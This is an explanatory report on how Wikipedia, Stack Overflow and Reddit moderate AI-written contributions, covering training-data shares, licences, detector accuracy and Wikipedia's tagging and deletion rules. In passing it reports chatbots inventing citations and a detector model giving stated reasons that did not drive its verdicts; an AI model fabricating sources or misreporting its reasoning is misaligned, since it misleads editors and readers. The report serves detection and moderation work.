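# How Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit handle AI-written contributions, and what that means for AI training data

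## What these communities produce and how AI developers use it

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit are knowledge communities, websites whose members write nearly all the content and check and rank it for public use, mostly without pay. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia, Stack Overflow is a collection of programming questions and answers, and Reddit is a set of discussion forums on almost any subject. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learned to write partly from these sites. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes question-and-answer communities as a seed of the early training data for today's models.

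Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have been pasting model output into Wikipedia articles, Stack Overflow answers and Reddit comments, and volunteers have to decide whether to keep it. The text they keep can end up in the training data of later models.

### Who writes and who checks

The English Wikipedia, the largest of more than 300 language editions, has about 7.3 million articles. About 250,000 accounts edit it in a given month, but only a little over 30,000 make more than five edits. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, runs the servers and leaves the writing to volunteers.

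Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and changes usually appear immediately, before anyone checks them. Each article has a public history, so editors can undo a bad change with a click, which Wikipedians call a revert. Editors keep watchlists of articles they care about, and patrollers review new pages. Editors discuss disagreements on the article's talk page, where an uninvolved editor may close a long dispute by weighing the arguments. About 800 administrators can delete or lock pages, but the role gives them no extra say over content. The main standard for content is verifiability, which means that a reader must be able to find each claim in the source cited for it. Editors may therefore remove a sentence that has no source, even if it is correct.

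On Stack Overflow, one person posts a narrow question, others answer, and readers vote each answer up or down. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. Acceptance shows that the answer satisfied someone with the problem, while votes show what other readers thought, sometimes years later, and the accepted answer may not have the most votes. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened the site in 2008, and it became the flagship of Stack Exchange, a network of sites that use the same model for subjects such as mathematics, physics and system administration. By June 2025 Stack Overflow held over 24 million questions and 36 million answers, although the number of new questions has fallen steeply.

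Votes also change the writer's reputation, a points score that unlocks privileges on the site. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's private-team product, lists 10 points for an upvote, 15 for an accepted answer and minus 2 for a downvote. Voting down someone else's answer also takes a point from the voter. On the public site, members need 15 points to vote up, 50 to comment and 125 to vote down, according to Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*. They calculate that 38% of active users have enough points to vote down, so downvotes come from a minority who have already earned some reputation. Elected moderators handle what voting doesn't, such as flagged posts and suspensions.

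Reddit is far bigger and much less uniform. It had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of each of its separate communities, called subreddits. In a report to the state of California covering the first half of 2024, Reddit wrote that these volunteers carry out most community moderation without the company's involvement. Employees enforce a site-wide policy, and the company reserves the right to overturn a moderator's decision or remove the moderator. Readers vote on posts and comments, but no site-wide rule requires a source. One subreddit can require referenced answers from specialists while another does not, so the fact that a comment comes from Reddit is very little evidence of how carefully anyone checked it.

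### Text and recorded judgments

AI developers take both text and people's judgments of that text from these sites. They use the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection. The judgments are recorded as votes, accepted answers, reverts and deletions.

Three published training collections give an idea of the amounts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes the data OpenAI used for GPT-3, *The Pile* (Gao et al., 2020) presents an open collection for other researchers, and *LLaMA* (Touvron et al., 2023) lists the data sources for Meta's first LLaMA models. The table gives each source's share of the training mix, adjusted for text that the developers deliberately repeated.

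| Collection | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | Web pages chosen through Reddit links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3% | not listed | 22% |
| The Pile | 1.5% (English only) | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA | 4.5% | 2.0% | not listed |

These shares are small compared with general web crawls, which made up 60% of the GPT-3 training mix, but developers gave the community text extra weight. Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI gathered for GPT-3, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the text used in training. OpenAI deliberately favoured the sources it considered better, so it used the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average and less than half of the web crawl once. The listed shares may also understate how much community text was used, since a general crawl can pick up copies of the same pages.

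The last column of the table shows how community judgments shaped the data before training began. It doesn't refer to Reddit comments, which none of the three collections lists as a source. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, Radford, Wu, Child and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted to find decent web pages without paying anyone to choose them, so they took pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. They treated that score as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, useful or at least funny. GPT-3 and The Pile used extended versions of the same method. The LLaMA team instead used votes to sort the Stack Exchange answers under each question from highest score to lowest.

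It is harder to say how much Reddit's own conversations have contributed. A 404 Media article, *Reddit: 'We Are in the Early Stages of Monetizing Our User Base'*, quoted a securities filing in which the company called its users' posts an important mechanism for training language models. The claim is plausible, but Reddit sells access to those posts and was addressing investors.

The leading developers do not disclose the mix of training data behind their recent frontier models, and OpenAI declined to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset when it published its report on the model in 2023. The shares above are the best public guide, but they could be well off for a model trained in 2026, so any current percentage would be a guess. It seems safe to conclude that community text was a small but favoured part of the data in the early 2020s.

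Developers can also use the recorded judgments after pretraining. When two answers to the same question have different scores, a developer can treat the pair as preference data, a record that people judged one response better than another, and train a model to produce the kind people prefer. Stack Exchange suits this well because it groups competing answers under the same question.

The record of votes and reverts is noisy, though. Pang and colleagues note that voting ranks content by popularity, which can reinforce dominant views and bury minority ones. An answer posted in the first few minutes also has longer to collect votes than a better one posted a week later. Some voters aren't real, and Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports the company's figure of close to two million inauthentic votes revoked every day in 2026. On Wikipedia, a revert looks much the same whether the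 change was false, lacked a source, or was part of a fight between editors.

### What the licences allow

Wikipedia and Stack Exchange publish their text under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, or CC BY-SA. Anyone may copy, alter or sell the text, provided they credit the source and put any adapted version they publish under the same licence or a compatible one. Wikipedia uses version 4.0. On Stack Exchange the version depends on the date of the post. According to Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?*, version 2.5 applies to posts from before 8 April 2011, 3.0 to posts from then until 2 May 2018, and 4.0 to posts since.

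Reuse was the purpose of this arrangement from early on. In *Attribution Required* (2009), Stack Overflow described its content as "intended to be shared and remixed", offered all of it as a bulk download, and complained about websites that were republishing answers without credit. The terms were already that anyone could reuse the archive if they gave credit. At that time, a breach was easy to see because the copied answer appeared on the page without its author's name.

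Model training makes it less clear how contributors should be credited. A model's reply may draw on patterns from many posts without reproducing any of them, which leaves no obvious place for the credit. Scholtz and colleagues found Stack Overflow contributors complaining that a licence designed for human readers loses its practical force when posts are used for training. Whether training triggers the licence's conditions at all is a legal question, made harder by the licence's age.

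Under Reddit's user agreement of September 2024, authors keep ownership of their posts but grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence that it can pass on to others. The agreement lists AI training as an example of a permitted use, and authors waive any claim to attribution. The version that took effect on 1 July 2026 still contained the licence clause, as quoted in *Reddit sells your posts to train AI*, a blog post by the software vendor Redact. Outsiders may not use the content commercially without a written agreement or scrape the site without prior written consent.

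When Wikipedia editors save an edit, they give everyone permission to reuse it, and the Wikimedia Foundation can't withdraw that permission. Reddit users give permission to Reddit, which can then sell access to AI developers or refuse it.

### The kinds of AI use a community may meet

"AI-written" covers several practices, and they put different burdens on whoever has to check the result.

In the heaviest use of AI, a contributor asks a model for a complete text and posts the result. Richard Knipel, a Wikipedia contributor, used ChatGPT to write the first draft of the article "Artwork title" on 6 December 2022, within days of the program's release. Another editor who tried the early version of ChatGPT found that it gave a decent overview of a topic but invented its citations. Because the model supplies the facts, wording and references, a reviewer has to check all three.

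In a rewrite, a person supplies the material and the model changes the prose. The model may also change the facts, since it can turn "may have caused" into "caused" or attach a reference to a sentence it no longer supports. A copyedit is lighter. It corrects spelling, grammar and the occasional clumsy phrase, and on Wikipedia a reviewer can see each altered word by comparing the two versions. The line between a rewrite and a copyedit is not firm. Someone who asks for a copyedit may get back a paragraph with almost every sentence changed, and may still honestly call it a copyedit.

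Wikipedia's contributors used machine translation for years before ChatGPT. Having the original to compare against helps people check a translation, but they need to read both languages. An accurate translation will also carry over any errors in the original.

Autonomous agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. An agent could find an unanswered question, write a reply, post it and respond to objections, possibly without a human reading any of it. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, with approval and human supervision. One of the first, rambot, turned census data into short articles on most of the towns and counties in the United States. Because rambot worked from a known set of figures, a volunteer who understood the census table and how it was converted into text could predict what the bot would write about any town. A mistake in the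 conversion would recur in a pattern, whereas an agent built on a language model can make a different mistake in every article.

These differences carry over into training data. An article copyedited with AI still contains a person's knowledge and choice of sources, while a fully generated one may contain neither. Any count of "AI text" that combines the two will be hard to interpret.

### The cost of writing and the cost of checking

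Suppose, for illustration, that a plausible encyclopedia article takes one minute to generate and an hour to check properly, which means finding each claim in its source. If ten volunteers each spend an hour a day checking articles, one person can use up all of that time by generating articles for ten minutes a day.

Suppose writing such an article by hand takes four hours. Ten people would then each have to write for four hours to create the same ten hours of checking. The effort of writing used to limit how many articles reviewers received. Reviewers could also infer that a writer probably cared about the article, since few people would otherwise spend an afternoon on it.

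Reviewers can save time by throwing out the obvious failures first. Say a share *p* of the articles can be rejected in two minutes, because a cited book doesn't exist or the contributor has left in a chatbot's remark to its user. The average checking time per article, in minutes, is then

2*p* + 60(1 − *p*).

If half the articles fail this way, the average is 31 minutes. If nine in ten do, it is 7.8 minutes, which is still nearly eight times as long as generation took. The one plausible article in ten accounts for 6 of those minutes. Better models will probably increase the average review time before they reduce it. They leave fewer obvious traces, so *p* falls, and a reviewer who doesn't yet trust them has to do the full check more often, even if it turns up fewer errors.

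Wikipedia had a version of this problem long before language models. Vandalism such as obscenities and blanked pages takes almost no effort, but editors spot it at a glance and typically undo it within minutes. Plausible falsehoods are harder to catch. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote in the biography of John Seigenthaler, an American journalist, that he had been a suspect in the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and the claim stood for four months. Generated articles are often hard to catch in the same way, yet as easy to produce as vandalism.

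The time it takes to check a contribution varies by site. On Stack Overflow, checking an answer may mean running the code, and readers who vote for an answer because its explanation sounds right have skipped that step. On Reddit, the discussion has often moved on before anyone could finish checking a long comment. Software can shorten the work by testing whether a cited page exists or comparing a claim with its source, but this helps less when the source is a printed book or is behind a paywall.

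Using AI isn't wasteful in itself. A contributor who generates a draft in a minute and then spends an hour checking it against the sources has done checking that the community would otherwise have to do. The problem arises when contributors leave that checking to others, and a reviewer can't easily tell from the finished page whether it has been done.

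## Judging whether a contribution was written by AI

Moderators who suspect that an AI model wrote a contribution usually start with the evidence that is quickest to check. They can see the wording immediately and open the contributor's history with a click. In communities that accept detectors, they can get a score in seconds. Checking the citations can take an hour, so moderators tend to do it last, although on Wikipedia this check decides whether the text can stay.

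### Features of the text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors describe what they look for in *Signs of AI writing*, a long guide from WikiProject AI Cleanup with dated examples from real articles and drafts. The guide is advice rather than policy. According to the project, AI prose is recognisable because a model produces what is statistically likely, so rare and specific facts tend to give way to common, flattering generalities. In the project's example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry".

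The early examples are easy to spot. In June 2023 someone added a passage to the Wikipedia article on Alamata, an Ethiopian district, that began "Nestled within the breathtaking region of Gonder" and went on to describe a vibrant town with a rich cultural heritage. "Delve" and "intricate" became known as hallmarks of ChatGPT's prose, as the Reuters Institute noted in *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. In 2024 and 2025 editors kept finding sentences that inflated a subject's importance, such as a claim that the founding of a Catalan statistics office marked "a pivotal moment". They also found a stock ending, for example in the article on the Panama Canal, that opened with "Despite its success", listed some challenges and finished with the subject's bright prospects.

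Newer models praise their subjects less openly, and the signs of AI writing have shifted from stock phrases towards structure and formatting. In October 2026, the project's list of the most common signs began with Markdown, formatting marks that chatbots use and Wikipedia normally doesn't. The other signs listed were AI-written edit summaries, disclaimers about which sources were available, canned remarks about media coverage, and vague statements of connection. An example of the last is a July 2026 draft about the musician Hans Vermeersch, which describes him as "associated with musical education" in a town where he taught the violin.

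A few traces leave little doubt that AI wrote a contribution. A July 2026 comment on Wikipedia's noticeboard for AI problems offered "several neutral, Wikipedia-style paraphrases" and marked the first as recommended. The contributor had evidently pasted in the chatbot's whole reply.

Vocabulary is much weaker evidence, because models learned these words from people. Pew Research Center counted AI-typical words such as "boasts" and "vibrant" in 490,000 English web pages. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 28 in mid-2025, then slipped to 26 at the start of 2026. At that rate, a 500-word page contains 1.3 of them on average, so one such word is not good evidence of AI writing. The project's guide recommends looking for a combination of signs, as The Decoder reported. It also warns editors against only removing the signs, because that makes AI text harder to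 spot without correcting any invented facts.

Most people are poor judges of AI text. The project cites a study of German theses in which readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and mistook 36% of the human ones for AI. Practice seems to help a lot. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who regularly use AI writing tools caught 90% of AI texts and mistook only 3.3% of human ones for AI, while people who rarely use them did little better than guessing. Experienced patrollers may be closer to the regular users, but nobody has tested them on Wikipedia articles written by 2026 models.

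### The contributor's behaviour

If an account publishes three 1,500-word articles within ten minutes, the contributor must have prepared the text elsewhere, because no one types anywhere near 450 words a minute. The text may have come from a chatbot, or the contributor may have spent a month drafting offline and pasted everything in at once. The account's history usually helps to distinguish the two, since a person who drafts offline rarely publishes like this every evening on unrelated subjects. Such a person can also normally answer a question about the sources.

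Editors often rely on evidence about a contributor's behavior. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons English Wikipedia editors gave for tagging pages as AI-generated. Of these reasons, 21.7% mentioned a pattern of AI use by the same contributor, and only 2.5% mentioned rapid edits. Other editors pointed to very large additions, a sudden change in someone's writing style, or an admission of AI use.

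A pattern across an account's articles saves reviewers time, since a reviewer who has found invented sources in five of them has good reason to look at the sixth. But if the first judgment was wrong, reviewers start out suspicious of every later article by that person.

### How detectors work

An AI detector estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. The two main types work differently, so they tend to make different mistakes.

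Perplexity methods use the fact that a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The detector runs a text through a model and looks up the probability of each token that actually came next. Averaging the negative logarithms gives

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*),

where *xᵢ* is the *i*th of *n* tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of *L*. Models tend to pick likely tokens, so the text they write usually has a low *L*.

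This number is misleading on its own. A legal formula typed by a person scores low because it is familiar, and a chatbot's answer to a bizarre request scores high because the subject is bizarre. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for the subject by using a second, closely related model. It calculates *X*, the surprise of one model's predictions as measured by the other, averaged over the text, and then divides *L* by *X*. For illustration, suppose *X* is 2.8. If *L* is 2.0, the ratio is 0.71, and the wording is more predictable than a model's own choices would be expected to be, which points to a machine. If *L* is 3.1, the ratio is 1.11, which points to a person. The method doesn't need to learn from labelled examples of AI text.

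Pangram, a commercial detector that Wiki Education uses to screen its student editors' work, is a neural network classifier trained on human and AI texts. Emi and Spero (2024) describe its training in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They search large collections of human writing for texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-written, have a language model write a counterpart to each one, and train the classifier again on the pairs. Because the texts in each pair cover similar topics, the classifier can't rely on topic to tell them apart.

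A third option is to ask a chatbot, though older models do this poorly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models the same plain prompt. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A chatbot can also be cheaper than Pangram 4.1, which cost $376 for 1,000 documents, compared with $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

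Chatbots also give reasons for their verdicts, with quotations that a moderator can look up, but the stated reason may not be the real one. For 9.5% of the fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

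### How often detectors are wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) advise anyone choosing a detector to look at its false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags as AI, and its false negative rate, the share of AI texts it misses. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate.

Four tests from 2026 measured false positives on writing that almost certainly came from people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, used web pages archived between 2019 and 2021. Epoch AI, a research group, used passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, used research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, combined English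 texts from public collections of essays, reviews, fiction, news and Wikipedia text.

| Test | Human texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | Pangram 4 | 2 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | Pangram's open model | 1,593 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | Pangram 4.1 | 0 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | Gemini 4 Carbon (prompted) | 1 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 |
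| Epoch AI | 495 | GPTZero | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | Originality.ai | 19 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | Pangram 3.2 | 0 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | GPTZero | 0 |

Pangram says version 4 wrongly flags one in about 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. At that rate, 20,100 pages would produce 0.8 false flags on average, so finding two is consistent with Pangram's figure. A detector that wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 texts would have a reasonable chance of flagging none of 9,687, so the zeros don't rule out a rate that high. Still, the evidence that the best commercial detectors have a false positive rate far below 1% on ordinary older writing now looks solid.

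Results for one detector don't always apply to others with the same name. Pangram's open model is a smaller program that anyone can download. Visokay and colleagues set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page templates. A community that chooses a free detector for its benchmark score could wrongly flag more human writing than it expects.

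Detectors also catch nearly all the AI text that people generate with a simple request. Epoch AI had three models write 297 passages from prompts a few words long, and no detector missed more than two. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%, and scientific writing was the hardest to detect. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts in the larger collection that Desai and colleagues used. Tools that rewrite AI text to disguise it lower detection rates, to below 4% in Karr and colleagues' test.

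Detectors perform worse outside English. In the multilingual benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the non-English AI texts, Pangram's open model 36.3% and Binoculars 15.1%. Models from around 2023 wrote those texts, so the rates for current models may be higher or lower. Most Wikipedia editions are not in English, and at that rate a patroller there who accepted every text Pangram 4 didn't flag would let through about three in ten AI texts.

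Mixed authorship poses a different problem because people disagree about how to label it. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that a model had edited as AI prose, including one set in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so they didn't score it on these texts. Under their stricter definition, the best prompted models classified 77% to 81% of the texts correctly. Visokay and colleagues tested heavier AI use, in 258 English texts that people had written with a model that typically produced about three-quarters of the words. Pangram's open model flagged 94.2% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34.1%.

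Moderators also can't safely rely on a detector's labels for individual sentences. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) reports small trials in which Pangram 4.1 sometimes put an unchanged sentence in different categories in different versions of a text. The trials were too few to give an error rate, but they show that the surrounding text can affect how the detector labels a passage, which matters for articles edited by many people.

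Researchers usually can't confirm whether a suspected news article was written by AI. Desai and colleagues ran prompted models on 1,000 articles published after the models' release. The models agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98% of the articles, and flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Nobody outside the newsrooms knows which detector was right when they disagreed, and two detectors can make the same mistake. The same uncertainty applies to *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), which used Pangram to classify about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search tools as AI-generated. If a detector flags a news story cited on Wikipedia, an editor has reason to look for a better source, but the flag doesn't establish who wrote the story.

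A second detector is most useful when it is a different type from the first. Pangram's open model and Binoculars both wrongly flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, or about 0.3%. Visokay and colleagues would have expected 5,422 if the two detectors' errors were unrelated, so the two rarely make the same mistake on human text. Pangram 4 and the open model, however, tend to miss the same AI texts, so when neither flags a text, the second result adds little evidence that a human wrote it.

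### What a flag means when AI text is rare

How far to trust a flag depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI text is in the collection. For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate might check 10,000 contributions. If 1,000 of them were AI-written, it would flag about 900 of those and 90 human-written ones, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. If only 100 were AI-written, it would flag about 90 of those and 99 human-written ones, so about 48% of its flags would be correct.

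If a detector catches 90% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the share of its flags that are right depends on how common AI-generated texts are. If 15% of 10,000 contributions are AI-generated, it catches 1,350 of the 1,500 AI texts and wrongly flags 85 of the 8,500 human texts, so 94% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-generated, it catches 90 of 100 and wrongly flags 99 of 9,900, so 48% of its flags are right. In the second case, a moderator who acts on every flag will make more false accusations than correct ones.

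In general, with sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *π* (the share of texts that are AI-generated), the share of flags that are right is

*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

When AI text is rare, the reliability of a flag depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. The next table holds sensitivity at 90% and uses false positive rates from the studies above.

| False positive rate | Flags right if 15% are AI | Flags right if 1% are AI |
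|---|---|---|
| 7.9% (Pangram's open model on old web pages) | 67% | 10% |
| 3.3% (people who often use ChatGPT) | 83% | 22% |
| 1% (the example) | 94% | 48% |
| 0.01% (Pangram 4 on old web pages) | 99.9% | 99% |

Much of the older advice against detectors assumed error rates like those in the upper rows. If Pangram 4 does as well on a site's own contributions as it did on old web pages, base rates are no longer a strong objection to it. Whether it does is uncertain, because no published test covers Stack Overflow answers, which are full of code, or two-line Reddit comments.

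Moderators rarely scan everything. They tend to run a detector on text that already looks odd, where AI text is more common than on the site as a whole, so a larger share of the flags are correct. Scanning every edit lowers that share and exposes regular contributors to repeated checks. At a 1% false positive rate, someone who makes 100 contributions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person whose natural style sets off the detector once is likely to set it off repeatedly, while most others never do. Researchers who only want to estimate the total amount of AI text can correct for known error rates, but moderators can't use that correction to decide whether a particular person used AI.

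### Checking the citations

Invented references were among the first faults that Wikipedia editors noticed in ChatGPT's drafts, and they remain some of the best evidence of AI writing, because people seldom make up a book. A reviewer can start with quick checks of ISBNs and links. The last digit of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is calculated from the other digits, so a randomly invented number fails the check about nine times in ten. A link may lead nowhere, or only to a newspaper's front page. Some links carry a tracking tag that names a chatbot as their source, though this only shows that the contributor used a chatbot to search.

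Each of these can have an innocent explanation, since web pages disappear and people mistype numbers. One dead link in a 2009 article is normal, but a new article with six references to sources that never existed is very hard to explain unless someone used a language model.

Checking whether a source supports a sentence takes longer than checking whether the source exists. A mismatch is also weaker evidence of AI writing than a nonexistent source, since people misread sources too. Wikipedia editors can still remove the unsupported claim without accusing anyone of using AI, because it fails verifiability whoever wrote it. On Stack Overflow, running the code is a rough equivalent. Most of Reddit has no similar check, so moderators there have to rely more on style and account history.

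### The reasons Wikipedia editors give

Morgenstern and colleagues compiled the fullest record of how volunteers make these judgments. It covers all 11,882 times an editor put the "AI-generated" tag on an English Wikipedia page between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors gave an optional reason 6,046 times, nearly always after November 2025. The researchers labeled these reasons by hand, using 467 labels. Many reasons received several labels, so the shares of the nine most common labels add up to more than 100%.

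| What the editor cited | Share of stated reasons |
|---|---|
| The *Signs of AI writing* guide | 40.4% |
| "etc" | 34.0% |
| The AI noticeboard | 29.8% |
| Vocabulary typical of language models | 24.3% |
| A pattern of AI use by the same contributor | 21.7% |
| Signs of a model from a particular year | 16.4% |
| Superficial analysis | 16.0% |
| Promotional tone | 13.2% |
| Undue emphasis on significance | 8.6% |

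No label for false or broken citations reached the top 25. Editors worded that complaint in dozens of ways, so the ranking understates how common it is, but complaints about style still seem to dominate.

These 11,882 opinions are not independent, because three of the 797 editors who placed tags account for about 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. The table therefore mostly describes the habits of a very small group, and the 34% for "etc" may well reflect one or two editors' habit of ending sentences with it.

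The reasons editors gave for tagging articles also became much less specific. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share that cited any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, while the share that referred to an outside page, such as the guide or the noticeboard, rose above 80%. Of 1,801 references to the noticeboard, 1,475 were only a link. The most prolific taggers started this practice, and other editors adopted it about two months later. It is a reasonable way to save effort when one discussion covers all of a contributor's work, but someone who wants to contest the tag on a particular article gets a link to a discussion instead of a specific reason to respond to.

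The list of possible signs keeps growing. The researchers fitted Heaps' law, *V* = *KN*^*β*, which relates the number of distinct labels, *V*, to the total number of times editors used any label, *N*. They found *β* = 0.59, which means that the number of distinct labels grows by about 50% each time total uses double. Editors used 212 of the labels only once. Those who cited the guide used a narrower range of labels, as one would expect if they had learned what to look for from the same page. Sixty-six of the taggers had also edited the guide, so its contents and the editors' habits influence each other.

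Morgenstern and colleagues also analysed 74 surveys of high school students and undergraduates in Vermont. More than 90% of the respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. They described AI writing as neutral, unemotional and short of opinions, while Wikipedia's editors complained of promotional language and text that was "too enthusiastic". The students also disagreed with one another about whether AI prose was flowery or plain, and whether grammatical mistakes or the lack of them were a sign of AI.

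The researchers attribute this to people noticing writing that doesn't suit its setting, such as a balanced summary from a friend or a gushing encyclopedia article. That explanation fits the evidence well, but the two groups may also have seen different AI text, since chatbots write differently when asked for advice than when asked for an article. Unsuitable writing also isn't necessarily AI writing, since press officers and keen newcomers gush too. The study didn't test whether the tags were correct, so it doesn't show how often editors confuse the two.

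### False accusations and second-language writers

The best-known worry about detectors is that they mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays written for an English proficiency exam. This is probably because learners use common words and safe constructions, which a language model predicts easily, so their writing can have low perplexity, as AI text does. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors in which accuracy on human writing fell from 96% to 76% when the text had been machine-translated into English.

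Newer detectors appear to be much better at handling non-native writers' English, although there is little direct evidence. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram showed no bias against non-native writers, but they were testing their own product. The two flags on 20,100 old web pages are more persuasive. That random sample must have included many pages by non-native writers, and a detector that flagged even 1% of those would very probably have made more than two errors. Still, nobody recorded the writers' first languages, and web pages differ from learners' essays. Pangram's open model had a 28.5% error rate on bilingual pages, so free tools may still be biased against non-native writers.

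People who write their own text and ask a model to improve the English probably now face the larger risk. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rework abstracts without seeing the full papers. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the reworked abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. The prompt asked for better prose and at least some changes, so this went further than correcting grammar, and the newer abstracts may have contained AI text to begin with. The flags are not exactly mistakes, since a model did choose many of the words, but they become unjust when a moderator treats them as proof that the contributor did no work.

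Human judgment can also be unfair to second-language writers. Morgenstern and colleagues recorded reasons for suspecting AI that include grammatical errors, strange word choices, being a new user, and writing that is "suspiciously sophisticated". A careful second-language writer could match all of these in a first article. Replacing the detector with an experienced reader doesn't obviously help. The skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly accused 3.3% of human authors, hundreds of times Pangram 4's rate on old web pages.

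An accusation is also hard to take back. Pangram Labs' *Model Card for Pangram 3.3* says the detector's errors may lead to reputational damage and emotional trauma. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. Volunteers have less at stake than prizewinners, but a suspension can end years of work on a site. False accusations were part of the 2023 dispute between Stack Overflow's moderators and the company over detectors.

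Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before deciding anything. Wikipedia editors can get that explanation by asking which page of the source supports a doubtful sentence. Someone who has read the source can usually answer, even if a chatbot helped with the wording.

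## Setting and enforcing a rule on Wikipedia

Volunteers on each language edition of Wikipedia make its rules through open discussion. On the English edition, a proposal that wins broad agreement can become a guideline, which editors should generally follow, though they may make exceptions. English Wikipedia took more than three years after the release of ChatGPT to agree on a guideline covering all AI-written text in articles.

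### How editors arrived at a ban

Editors started drafting rules for language models in 2023, but their early proposals failed. Some editors found the wording too vague to enforce, and others found it too strict. An outright ban seemed too harsh then because some experienced editors were already getting useful first drafts from ChatGPT.

It also wasn't obvious that Wikipedia needed a new rule, because its verifiability policy already ruled out invented references and its neutrality policy ruled out gushing articles. In February 2026, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* still gave this overlap with existing policies as the reason the site had no single AI policy, only provisions scattered across its rules on images, sources, comments and deletion. But applying the older rules was slow, because an editor had to find a specific fault in each passage.

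In December 2023 editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to share this work. They could tag and repair articles, but deleting one was often slow. Wikipedia's guide to deletion sets out three routes. Speedy deletion lets an administrator delete a page at once if it meets one of a fixed list of criteria. An editor can also propose a deletion, which goes ahead if nobody objects. Every other case needs a discussion, during which the article can stay online for a week.

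In August 2025 editors opened the fast route to some AI-generated pages by adopting a new criterion, known as G15. It covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that nobody can have reasonably reviewed. Three kinds of evidence count:

- text meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a remark about the model's last training update
- references to books, articles or papers that don't exist, including links that lead nowhere
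- citations that make no sense where they stand, such as a paper on a beetle species in an article about computer science, an example from the policy that appears in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*

Editors kept to these three because they are the hardest to dispute. According to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, neither the other signs of AI writing nor a high detector score is enough for speedy deletion. The criterion was originally titled "LLM-generated pages without human review". By October 2026 the title had become "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", which better reflects the criterion's narrow scope.

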